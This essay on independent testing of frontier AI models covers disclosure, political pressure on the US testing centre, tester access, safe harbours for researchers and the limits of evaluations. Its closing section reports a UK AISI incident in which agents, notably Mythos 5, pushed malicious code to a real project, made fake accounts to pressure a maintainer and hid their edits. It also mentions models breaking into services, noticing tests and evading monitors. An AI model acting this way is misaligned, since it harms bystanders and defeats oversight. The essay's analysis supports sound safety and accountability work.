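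Outside testing can also cause incidents. Nolan reports that Irregular, a company hired to test a Meta model, set up an environment incorrectly and accidentally gave the model internet access. The model broke into another company's service and made unauthorised changes. In July, during tests by UK AISI, a government body, two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Government and private testers therefore both need good containment when they test hacking ability. Accreditation could cover containment, but if it is voluntary, it does not protect bystanders from testers that never apply.

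### Openness that depends on goodwill

Henry Papadatos, who heads the non-profit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' disclosures were good but rested only on "their goodwill", which he did not think was enough. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI wants compulsory incident reports and powers to investigate serious cases. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, had similarly argued in May that Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos may have been responsible, but that public safety should not depend on which chief executive is in charge.

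Voluntary disclosure is especially hard to sustain when rivals can stay quiet. A company that reports six incidents may look more dangerous than one that reports none, even if the second never looked for any. The more open company may then disclose less next time.

Governments could deal with this without making every test compulsory. Britain's corporate governance code asks listed companies either to follow certain practices or to explain publicly why they have not. A similar rule for AI could require each large developer to publish who tested a model, what access they had and what the developer removed from their report, or to state that nobody outside had tested it. Serious incidents such as break-ins would need a separate duty to report, because a company should not be able to offer an explanation instead of disclosing them. Developers could still choose their testers and methods, or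 refuse outside testing as long as they said so publicly.

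## Whether government testers can be protected from political pressure

A government tester does not need to please the companies it tests, but politicians choose its director, set its budget and can often decide what it publishes. They may want a lenient report on a company that they hope will beat its Chinese rivals, or a harsh one on a company they dislike. In 2026 the American testing centre, CAISI, lost two directors and much of its freedom to publish.

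### What happened at CAISSI in 2026

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead the centre. Transformer reported that the White House removed Burns after four days, partly because it disliked Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the department's milder account, that Burns was still going through the hiring process when officials picked somebody else. The replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and was a credible choice. But if having worked for an out-of-favour company disqualifies a candidate, the centre can't hire many of the people who understand frontier models best.

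On 5 May the department published a page about its new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. According to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, the page described checks for cyberattack risks, military misuse and other national security flaws. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the page had disappeared by 11 May. The department did not explain why. The deletion seems to have changed little, since the centre kept testing, but readers now had to rely on Microsoft's own account, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, for information about its agreement.

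In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out Trump's new executive order, according to unnamed sources in a *Wall Street Journal* story of 9 June that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises. The centre could continue testing internally. The sources linked the decision to fears that people would use models like Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Rivalry may also have played a part, because some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

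The halt was narrower than the headlines suggested. On 17 July, CAISI (2026) published an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. By December, NIST's list of releases also included reports on two more Chinese models and draft guidance on measuring uplift, but no recent assessment of an American model. That gap began before June, however, since the only pre-release test on the list dates from when the centre was still called the US AI Safety Institute.

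One of the July reports, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), shows how differently the centre treats the two countries' models. The Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17, on average, of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The "most cyber-capable U.S. models" reached step 28.5, but the report does not name them, so readers cannot tell which American models would be better than Kimi K3 at attacking a weakly defended company.

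Fall resigned in July after three months, and the department gave no reason. Morris reports in *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily and that the department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks. The White House had just launched "Gold Eagle", a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that also manages access to some advanced models, but did not list the centre among the participating agencies.

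Members of both parties objected to the silence. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, argued in a letter of 30 June that published findings help American developers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). On 13 August the California Democrat Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Secretary to explain the departures, the deleted page and the blocked reports. Khanna (2026) also complained that the centre no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although under Trump's AI Action Plan it was supposed to do so "as appropriate". Khanna's letter treats Fall as another director whom the White House forced out, but the public evidence shows only that Fall left.

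In the autumn, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported, and the centre became CAISSI. On 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials at the centre had been asked to answer informally to a White House office. The report cited two former officials who knew about the discussions. The centre still had no permanent director.

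### Whether the White House link helps or hurts

Critics told the Associated Press that the administration could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

The hopeful reading has some basis. The centre had little say in June, when the government restricted Anthropic's models and delayed OpenAI's. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) names the people who mattered that month, among them the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. A technical team that none of them listens to is independent but not much use. A direct line to the White House might have got the centre's results to them before they acted.

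But there is more evidence of harm so far. Publication has already stopped, while in November the centre's allocation was still $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. An informal arrangement is also a risky way to gain influence, because it may leave no record of what the White House asked the centre to change. A published agreement on who sees the results, and when, could give the centre the same audience and make interference easier to spot.

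### Why the British institute seems steadier

UK AISI has hardly more legal protection, since it sits inside a government department and has no regulatory powers or founding statute. Yet it says more in public about American models. In April 2026 its evaluation of Mythos showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, then told journalists that many countries wanted to learn from the institute, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In July UK AISI compared GLM-5.2's hacking ability with that of two named Anthropic models.

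UK AISI has also disclosed an incident that its officials could have kept quiet to avoid embarrassment. When agents in its cyber tests acted against real people and organisations, the institute published an incident report. The regulatory news service MLex reported that it had changed its testing rules.

This is partly because British ministers benefit from the institute's openness, which gives Britain a standing in AI that few other countries have. Most of the companies it might embarrass are American. British law also requires the government to recruit most civil servants on merit, which makes it harder for a minister to install an ally. But the government has signed partnership agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and wants their investment, so a future minister could find a critical report inconvenient. Jade Leung's second job, as the prime minister's AI adviser, creates the kind of closeness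 that worries critics in Washington. It is less alarming in London because the institute still publishes, and outsiders can look for signs of interference.

### A founding statute and longer budgets

Officials can reverse the decisions that set the centre's duties. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary renamed it and gave it new tasks in a department statement. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in late June 2026, would put the centre and its current work into law. It would also raise the centre's funding to $20 million and order a study of whether it should leave NIST. Transformer reports that lawmakers wanted to authorise much more, but a House rule capped the amount.

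A statute would stop a Commerce Secretary from closing the centre or rewriting its duties with a press release. It would not have kept Burns in the job or prevented the halt to publication unless it had specific rules on both. Even if a law keeps an agency open, the administration can still remove much of its staff. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has had its own statute since 2018, yet it has lost about a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center (2026).

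Even specific rules may not help if courts offer no remedy. American law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, the official who investigates misconduct inside an agency. Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025 without doing either. In September 2025, a judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone, because Trump could have given notice and dismissed them again.

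Multi-year funding protects against a different kind of pressure. A third of the centre's roughly $15 million for 2026 came from a two-year loan, and Congress decides on the rest annually. A president can also exploit one-year budgets. Under a 1974 law, a president who asks Congress to cancel funds may withhold them for 45 days while it considers the request. If the request arrives less than 45 days before the financial year ends, one-year money expires before Congress has to act. Trump used this method on $4.9 billion of foreign aid in August 2025, and the Supreme Court let the administration keep most of it frozen while a lawsuit continued. If the centre had $100 million to spend over five years, a president could use this method only in the final year.

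The director could still spend all five years' money testing Chinese models. Congress also gives up some control when it funds an agency for longer, which is one reason it does so sparingly.

### A duty to publish

A duty to publish would most directly address what went wrong in June. The law could require the centre to publish a short notice within 60 days of a model's launch, listing the version it tested, the risks it tested for, the access it had and its conclusions. Details that might help an attacker would go into a secret annex for Congress. An official who wanted to withhold the notice itself would have to sign a statement giving the reason.

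Protection for testers depends heavily on how the rule is worded. The AI Action Plan's phrase "as appropriate" let officials drop the propaganda results without openly disobeying the plan. An exemption for anything that touches national security would make a rule just as weak, because it would cover nearly all the centre's work.

An administration could also avoid awkward notices by having the centre test fewer American models, so the law would need to specify which models the centre must test. But while access is voluntary, a company that lends the centre an unreleased model today may refuse if every result becomes public two months after launch. Until Congress can compel access, it might be better to require the centre to publish that each test took place and its main conclusion, and leave the detailed findings to negotiation.

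### A separate agency after the Supreme Court's rulings

Moving the centre out of the Commerce Department would free it from that department's duty to promote business. Congress has traditionally given more protection from political pressure to bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which have several members from both parties who serve fixed terms. The law let a president remove these members only for reasons such as neglect of duty.

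This protection is now much weaker. The Supreme Court sided with Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which began when he dismissed a Democratic member of that commission. That ruling and *Loper Bright* are the two behind the Federation of American Scientists' preference for private auditors. Congress could still create an AI testing commission, but commissioners who displeased the White House might lose their jobs. A small agency with nobody else to defend it might even be easier to pressure than an office inside NIST, which has worked with industry for more than a century.

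*Loper Bright*, decided in 2024, affects an agency's judgement more than its staff. Judges used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, but now they decide for themselves what it means. If Congress let an agency block models that posed an "unacceptable" risk, a developer could ask a court to read that word more narrowly. Congress can limit this danger by stating that the agency has discretion to set the threshold. The ruling matters much less to a body that only runs tests and reports the results, because its reports do not order anyone to do anything.

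The same is probably true of protection from dismissal. The Court has objected mainly to officials who exercise the president's power without answering to the president, so Congress may have more freedom to protect a tester that cannot block a release or impose a fine. To do this, Congress would have to separate two jobs that the SAFE AI Act gives to the Commerce Department. A protected body would run the tests and publish the results, and a political official would decide what to do about them.

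Congress could also put the tester in the legislative branch. The president cannot dismiss the head of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, who serves a 15-year term. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so such a tester could not halt a model. It could investigate and report, as the office does now, but it would need a new legal right to examine companies' models. It would also be open to pressure from Congress, which developers lobby heavily.

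### Contractors and private bodies

A contractor-run research centre, like the national AI laboratory that the Federation of American Scientists proposed separately, would protect the scientists themselves. They would not be government employees, so no official could dismiss them for an unwelcome finding.

But the department that sponsors the laboratory would set its tasks and budget, and could insist on approving its publications. The laboratory's host may also be open to pressure. In 2025 the administration froze more than $2 billion in research grants to Harvard during a dispute over how the university was run. A university that hosted the AI laboratory might fear losing grants for its cancer research if the laboratory criticised a company the president liked. A non-profit with no other federal money would be a safer host, though it would depend entirely on that contract.

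A private body under public oversight can have its own income and employees. The obvious model is the PCAOB, the fee-funded board that inspects financial auditors. Congress let the SEC, which oversees the board, remove its members only for serious failings. The Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010, and the SEC removed the chairman in 2021 after the presidency changed parties. Since *Slaughter*, the SEC's own members may have little protection from the president, so a determined White House could probably put pressure on the board through them.

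This design still puts more people between a president and a test result than CAISI does. The White House would have to persuade the SEC, or its AI equivalent, to act against the board, and each step would give someone a chance to object or resign in public. The charter could also let the body's testers publish without the overseer's approval. The overseer could punish them afterwards, but the public would already have the report.

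### When secrecy is justified, and who could check it

Some results should stay secret for a time. If testers find a prompt that gets a model to help design a pathogen, publishing it before the developer has fixed the problem would endanger people. Security researchers who find a software flaw often give its maker 90 days to repair it before they publish. Private test questions and classified information about weapons also need to stay secret.

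None of this justifies hiding a test's existence or its general conclusion. The public had known from the British institute since April that Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, so attackers would have learned nothing new from an American report in June with the same finding. The centre later published weaknesses in GLM-5.2's safeguards. Anyone can download that model and no developer can repair the copies, so the report may have been more useful to attackers than a similar one about an American model whose maker could fix the fault.

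Testers can also publish results for many models together. According to MLex, a British report on more than 30 frontier models said that every model tested was vulnerable to jailbreaks. Combined results warn the public without pointing attackers to the weakest model. They are little help to a hospital choosing between two products, so they should supplement reports on named models.

Secrecy also has a commercial cost. In a letter that Senator Warner (2026) released on 4 August, senators warned that "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American models could make Chinese models look more predictable to customers, and they asked for a clear public framework.

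Under Trump's June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the government's classified cyber assessments with developers and researchers. The agency also uses software flaws for spying, so it has a reason to keep some of them secret. Someone outside the agency should be able to review the director's decisions.

Courts are a weak check on this kind of secrecy. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) covers Protect Democracy's freedom-of-information suit over the voluntary testing framework. The suit led to an agreement in September, but according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the national cyber director's office later declined to hand over key documents. The group can go back to court, but judges usually defer to officials about what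 would harm national security, and a case can outlast the models it concerns.

Congressional committees that handle intelligence can see classified results quickly, though few of their members could tell a sound test from a poor one. The committees could appoint a small panel of outside scientists with security clearances to read every withheld report and tell Congress whether the secrecy was necessary. The panel would need a right to the full test records, because a summary written by the officials who withheld the report could hide the problem. UK AISI could also repeat some of the American tests as a check, as its joint work with the American testers on Kimi K3 suggests. But it would need developers to give it access to their models, and Washington could stop sharing its own results at any time.

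## Whether testers get the access and legal protection they need

A well-funded and politically independent tester can still learn little about a model, because the developer decides what the tester may see and for how long. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Apollo Research had three days to test it for deception and sabotage, and could read the model's reasoning on only two of those days. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model often remarked that it was being tested. Because of these remarks and the short testing time, Apollo considered the low rates of misbehaviour to be weak evidence about the model's alignment.

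People who test without an invitation have a different problem, since a company can close their accounts or threaten to sue them.

### What each kind of access can show

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. The table covers the first two and adds access to staff.

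| What the tester gets | What it can find out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Whether an ordinary user can get harmful help | Whether the model lacks an ability or is only refusing |
| A version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who broke them | Abilities that the tester's prompts fail to bring out |
| Model internals and further training | Abilities and behaviours that prompts miss | How the company uses the model |
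| Training records | What the model has studied, and perhaps whether it has seen the test questions | How the finished model behaves |
| Staff and internal documents | Whether the company follows its own policy and reports its tests fairly | Faults that nobody at the company has noticed |

Access to internals helps most with rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A tester who can only send prompts and read replies needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. A tester who can see these probabilities can work out how likely the answer is from a single run, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If the answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02, its probability is 0.0001,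 or one in 10,000. The method covers only wordings that the tester has thought of, and it is harder to use on models that reason at length before they answer.

Fine-tuning, a short period of further training, helps testers find abilities that a model doesn't otherwise show. If a model fails a task but succeeds after training on a few hundred examples, it probably had most of the ability already. Testers with full access can also read and alter activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which such methods found dangerous abilities that prompting had missed.

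Some questions are about the company more than the model. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its GPT-5 results were not misleading. In early 2026, as METR noted in a review, Anthropic based a judgement about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, which nobody can check by prompting the model. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) says that an ordinary pre-release test cannot show whether training has made a model better behaved or only better at evading the company's monitors.

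Few tests need everything in the table. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. Testers would get ordinary query access and basic information for a minor update, some access to the model's internals for a significant jump in ability, and full access when the jump is very large or the release depends on the result. This is sensible, but someone has to judge the size of the jump before testing starts, and at present the developer does.

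### What developers grant in practice

The first five rows below come from a list of published testing times in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The blogger miclchen used an AI model to compile the list and spot-checked the results.

| Model | Tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
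| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Apollo Research | 3 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days |

Companies often don't disclose these times, so the table may not be typical. Charnock and colleagues find that testers with three weeks or less can usually run the tests they already have, but lack the time to design new ones or repeat those that failed. Apollo received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the release. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on schedule, since no rule required it to wait.

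At least for some risks, developers are more willing to give testers the model versions they need than the time. For SecureBio's capability tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI provided a version trained without the usual biological refusals and turned off the production filters. Four private red-teaming firms could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked each attack. But Apollo had never had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 to judge whether Astra noticed tests more often than its predecessors.

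Companies can share much more when they choose to. For a review in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its sabotage risk report and a draft critique by its own staff. It also answered written questions and let METR interview key employees.

Access is of limited use to the public if the tester can't publish what it finds. OpenAI had the right to block some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol, but not those based only on information already public. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* on four companies includes a useful safeguard. It states at the start that, except where noted, the companies redacted no information important to METR's conclusions. Every testing contract could give the tester the right to make such a statement, or to report that it can't. This would protect trade secrets and still warn readers when important evidence has been removed from a reassuring report.

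### What rules and promises require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most detailed rules on outside testing. Signing is voluntary, but a developer can use the Code to show that it complies with the AI Act. Most leading Western developers signed at least the safety chapter in 2025, but Meta declined.

Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, with two exceptions. A company can skip this testing if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Because the second exception lets companies legally forgo independent testing when testers are scarce, European governments have a practical reason to train more of them.

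The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Of the tests in the table, only METR's evaluation of GPT-5 comes close, with access starting four weeks before the model's release. The Code is vaguer about depth of access. It requires "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three phrases to their own three levels of access, but the AI Office does not have to read the Code that way.

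The Code also covers testing after release. Signatories must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. This gives evaluators much stronger publication rights than METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, each company selects the evaluators using criteria it writes itself.

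In the United States, Illinois's yearly audits require a developer to give at least one auditor access. The July House text of the federal FRONTIER Act is more detailed. It would give the largest developers' licensed auditors the same broad access as the yearly auditors, including access to models used only internally. Security restrictions on the auditors would have to be "narrowly tailored", and their reports would have to describe any material limit on access. Reporting these limits would take very little effort and would discourage petty obstruction.

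The bill entitles the auditor to access that is "reasonably necessary", but does not specify how many days the auditor can test a model or which versions it can test. A developer could argue that transcripts of its own tests are enough when the auditor wants to fine-tune the model. The Commerce Department's minimum requirements for assessments could settle much of what access is required in advance.

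Where no law applies, even a government tester like UK AISI may get only three working days with a model, as it did with Opus 4.6. Testers don't need the developer's permission to test models with downloadable weights. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests of two DeepSeek models that METR ran without the Chinese company's involvement.

### The risks for uninvited researchers

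Many people who find faults in AI models have no agreement with the developer. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists discoveries by such researchers, including jailbreaks in less widely spoken languages and ways to remove a model's safety training through the developer's fine-tuning service. The leading companies' terms of service prohibited much of this work.

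The most common punishment is losing an account. Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, one of Longpre's co-authors, after he showed that its image generator produced what he called visual plagiarism, and he quickly lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. Their paper withholds details of most other cases to protect the researchers, so outsiders cannot judge how common suspensions were. Even a small risk of suspension matters to an academic who needs the same account for all their other work. The paper reports that researchers respond to this risk by choosing milder topics or sharing their findings only with friends.

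Lawsuits are a more distant threat. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who bypasses technical locks on copyrighted work. Longpre and colleagues' examples of researchers facing legal action under these laws come from ordinary computer security. In the closest AI case, the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, and OpenAI alleged that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to gather evidence.

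The law has also become somewhat more favourable to researchers. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that a person with permission to use a computer does not break the fraud act just by using the computer for a forbidden purpose. A jailbreak from a valid account is therefore probably not hacking, although opening a new account after a ban is riskier. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding software flaws, said that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). For example, a researcher who checks whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women isn't looking for a security flaw.

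### Safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two promises. The first is a legal safe harbour, under which a company would not sue researchers who report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the only judge of whether researchers acted in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic had reserved the right to be. The second is a technical safe harbour, under which the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts and would restore any it had suspended by mistake.

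The second promise is harder to keep, because a researcher testing a jailbreak looks like a criminal using one. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for their use of the model. The University of Michigan played a similar role for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data. A company could instead keep control of access and run an open appeals process with independent reviewers. Vetting seems better for dangerous subjects like virology, while appeals would also help people with no institution behind them, such as Southen.

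Legal protection would depend on what a person did, so a criminal who claimed to be a researcher but used a jailbreak to attack a hospital would not qualify. A company's promise can't protect anyone from prosecution, so researchers who test whether an image generator will produce illegal pictures, for instance, would need the government to protect them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) made the case for a safe harbour to US policymakers.

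After reading an early draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to model vulnerability research and academic work on model safety, though the exact scope remained unclear. Other developers were slower, and Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research in January that any company can adopt. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, and to support researchers if someone else does.

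When HackerOne launched its standard, OpenAI and Anthropic still relied mainly on their own programmes. OpenAI chose the members of its red-teaming network and decided what they worked on. Some members worked as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy supported researchers' right to publish but asked them to agree the timing with the company. It defined good-faith research as a search for reportable vulnerabilities in information systems. This definition suits security problems, such as stolen passwords, better than problems with a model's behaviour, such as deceiving users.

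Governments could speed this up cheaply by buying AI systems only from companies whose safe harbour covers both safety and security research. Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors on the condition that they follow established best practices, which is reasonable for professionals with access to dangerous versions of a model. The simple rules in Longpre and colleagues' proposal should be enough for a student typing prompts into a public chatbot.

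### Why developers hold back

Developers have good reasons for some of their limits on testers' access. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are worth billions of dollars, and a thief who copied them could run the model without safeguards. A tester with access to a version that doesn't refuse requests could use it to plan a cyberattack. Even well-meaning testers could lose a laptop containing working jailbreaks, or later join a rival developer and unintentionally pass on what they had learned.

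Even a modest view of a model's internals can reveal secrets, as Nicholas Carlini and others showed in a 2024 attack that Charnock and colleagues cite. In its last step, a model might turn an internal list of 8,000 numbers into scores for 100,000 possible tokens. It uses the same grid of multipliers for every prompt, so the lists of scores can vary in at most 8,000 independent ways. An attacker who collects slightly more than 8,000 complete lists can count those ways and learn the length of the internal list, called the model's width. Developers usually keep the width secret and it would interest a competitor, but knowing it is very far from having a copy of the model.

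Developers can reduce most of these risks without shutting testers out. They can keep the weights on their own servers and let testers run fine-tuning and other deep tests through a controlled interface. They can also issue accounts that expire and log everything a tester opens. For the most sensitive documents, Charnock and colleagues point to the reading rooms, escorts and background checks that other industries use. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material to only part of the audit team, or having an AI model summarise what is too sensitive to share, though a developer that controlled the model could leave things out of the summaries.

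Limits on outgoing data are especially effective against model theft. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. If a testing room's connection let out only 10 megabytes a day, enough for several thousand pages of notes, copying the model through it would take more than 500 years.

Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer chip, could eventually let a tester run private questions on a private model without either side seeing the other's material. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools still handle very large computations poorly, and that enclaves require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

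These precautions cost money, and small testers can least afford them. A university group may have the best test for a biological risk but no guarded room or vetted staff, so a developer can fairly refuse it access to a model that has no safeguards. A government could pay for a few secure testing rooms that any accredited group could book, and for vetting the group's staff. The weights should stay with the developers, because a building that held several companies' models would attract spies. The rooms would need only a secure link to each developer's servers.

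A shared room would also make testers less dependent on the developer. In a company's offices, the company controls the opening hours and can ban notes, which makes mistakes more likely and findings harder to check again. In a government room, testers could keep their notes in a locked cabinet and consult them if someone disputed a finding. The developer would still see the queries that reached its servers, so the contract would have to forbid it from training the model on them. The developer could also refuse to connect unless a law or a large government customer required it to.

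## What outside tests can establish at present

Even a tester with full access to a model can report only what its methods can measure. Cotra (2026), one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, supports outside testing in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* but worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" implies more than the science can yet support. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. If Cotra is right, a law could require such a test and a developer could pass it without anyone learning whether the model was safe.

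### Can, cannot and will not

A test may support the claim that a model can do something, cannot do it, or will not do it in ordinary use.

One success is enough to show that a model can do something. If it breaks into a copy of a bank's network, it has that ability, however often it failed in other runs. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls such a result a lower bound, because the model can do at least this much. The tester still has to rule out cheating, and the result applies only to similar tasks. A model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly should do about as well on similar questions, but it may do much better or worse against a real company.

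It is harder to show that a model cannot do something than that it can, because failure has many possible causes. The tester may have written poor prompts, given the model too little time or left out a useful tool. The model may also have refused, or done badly on purpose. A tester would have to rule out all of these causes, as well as the possibility that a method nobody has invented yet would work. After release, a customer who connects the model to better software may get it to do something that no tester could.

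It is harder still to establish that a model will not do something it is able to do, because the claim covers every situation in which people might use it. The Center for Democracy and Technology points out that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse AI systems in different settings. The number of runs also limits what a tester can conclude. In one set of 300 simulated hacking exercises, described below, Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to send malicious code to an outsider. By the 3/*N* rule of thumb, this shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. If customers gave the model 100,000 similar tasks a month, a rate just under 1% would mean nearly 1,000 attempts a month. Even this calculation assumes that the runs were independent and that the model behaves the same way at work as in a test.

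### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight claims to argue that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, which means acting on aims their makers did not intend. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", and another is that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has not noticed. Other claims concern safeguards, which the company thinks would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model misbehaved.

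In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

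METR's agreement with Anthropic depended mostly on what the models could not do, and that reassurance will weaken as Anthropic trains more capable ones. Anthropic's own report lists similar limitations, including the possibility that abilities will change suddenly as models grow. A minister told only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss most of the review.

METR's other reviews show that outsiders can improve an argument even when no test can settle it. In May, METR (2026) reported that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in its staff survey as a "no", which matters because the survey had only 16 people and each answer was 6% of the result. METR also said it would probably have rejected the company's conclusion about automated research based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests. In the autumn, METR had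 much fuller access to company data when it examined the automated research section of the August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### The test that reached real people

In July 2026 UK AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had turned off the developers' filters against hacking and connected the agents to the open internet, so they could download tools as a human attacker would. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Nine of these ten were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An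 alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, submitted the code, and created fake accounts to pressure one of them into accepting it. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent also posted public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used its accounts. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

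Nobody had told the agents to deceive people. In some runs, the institute had set up the task incorrectly, so the agent believed it could succeed only by going beyond the intended limits. This error does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents did the same in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

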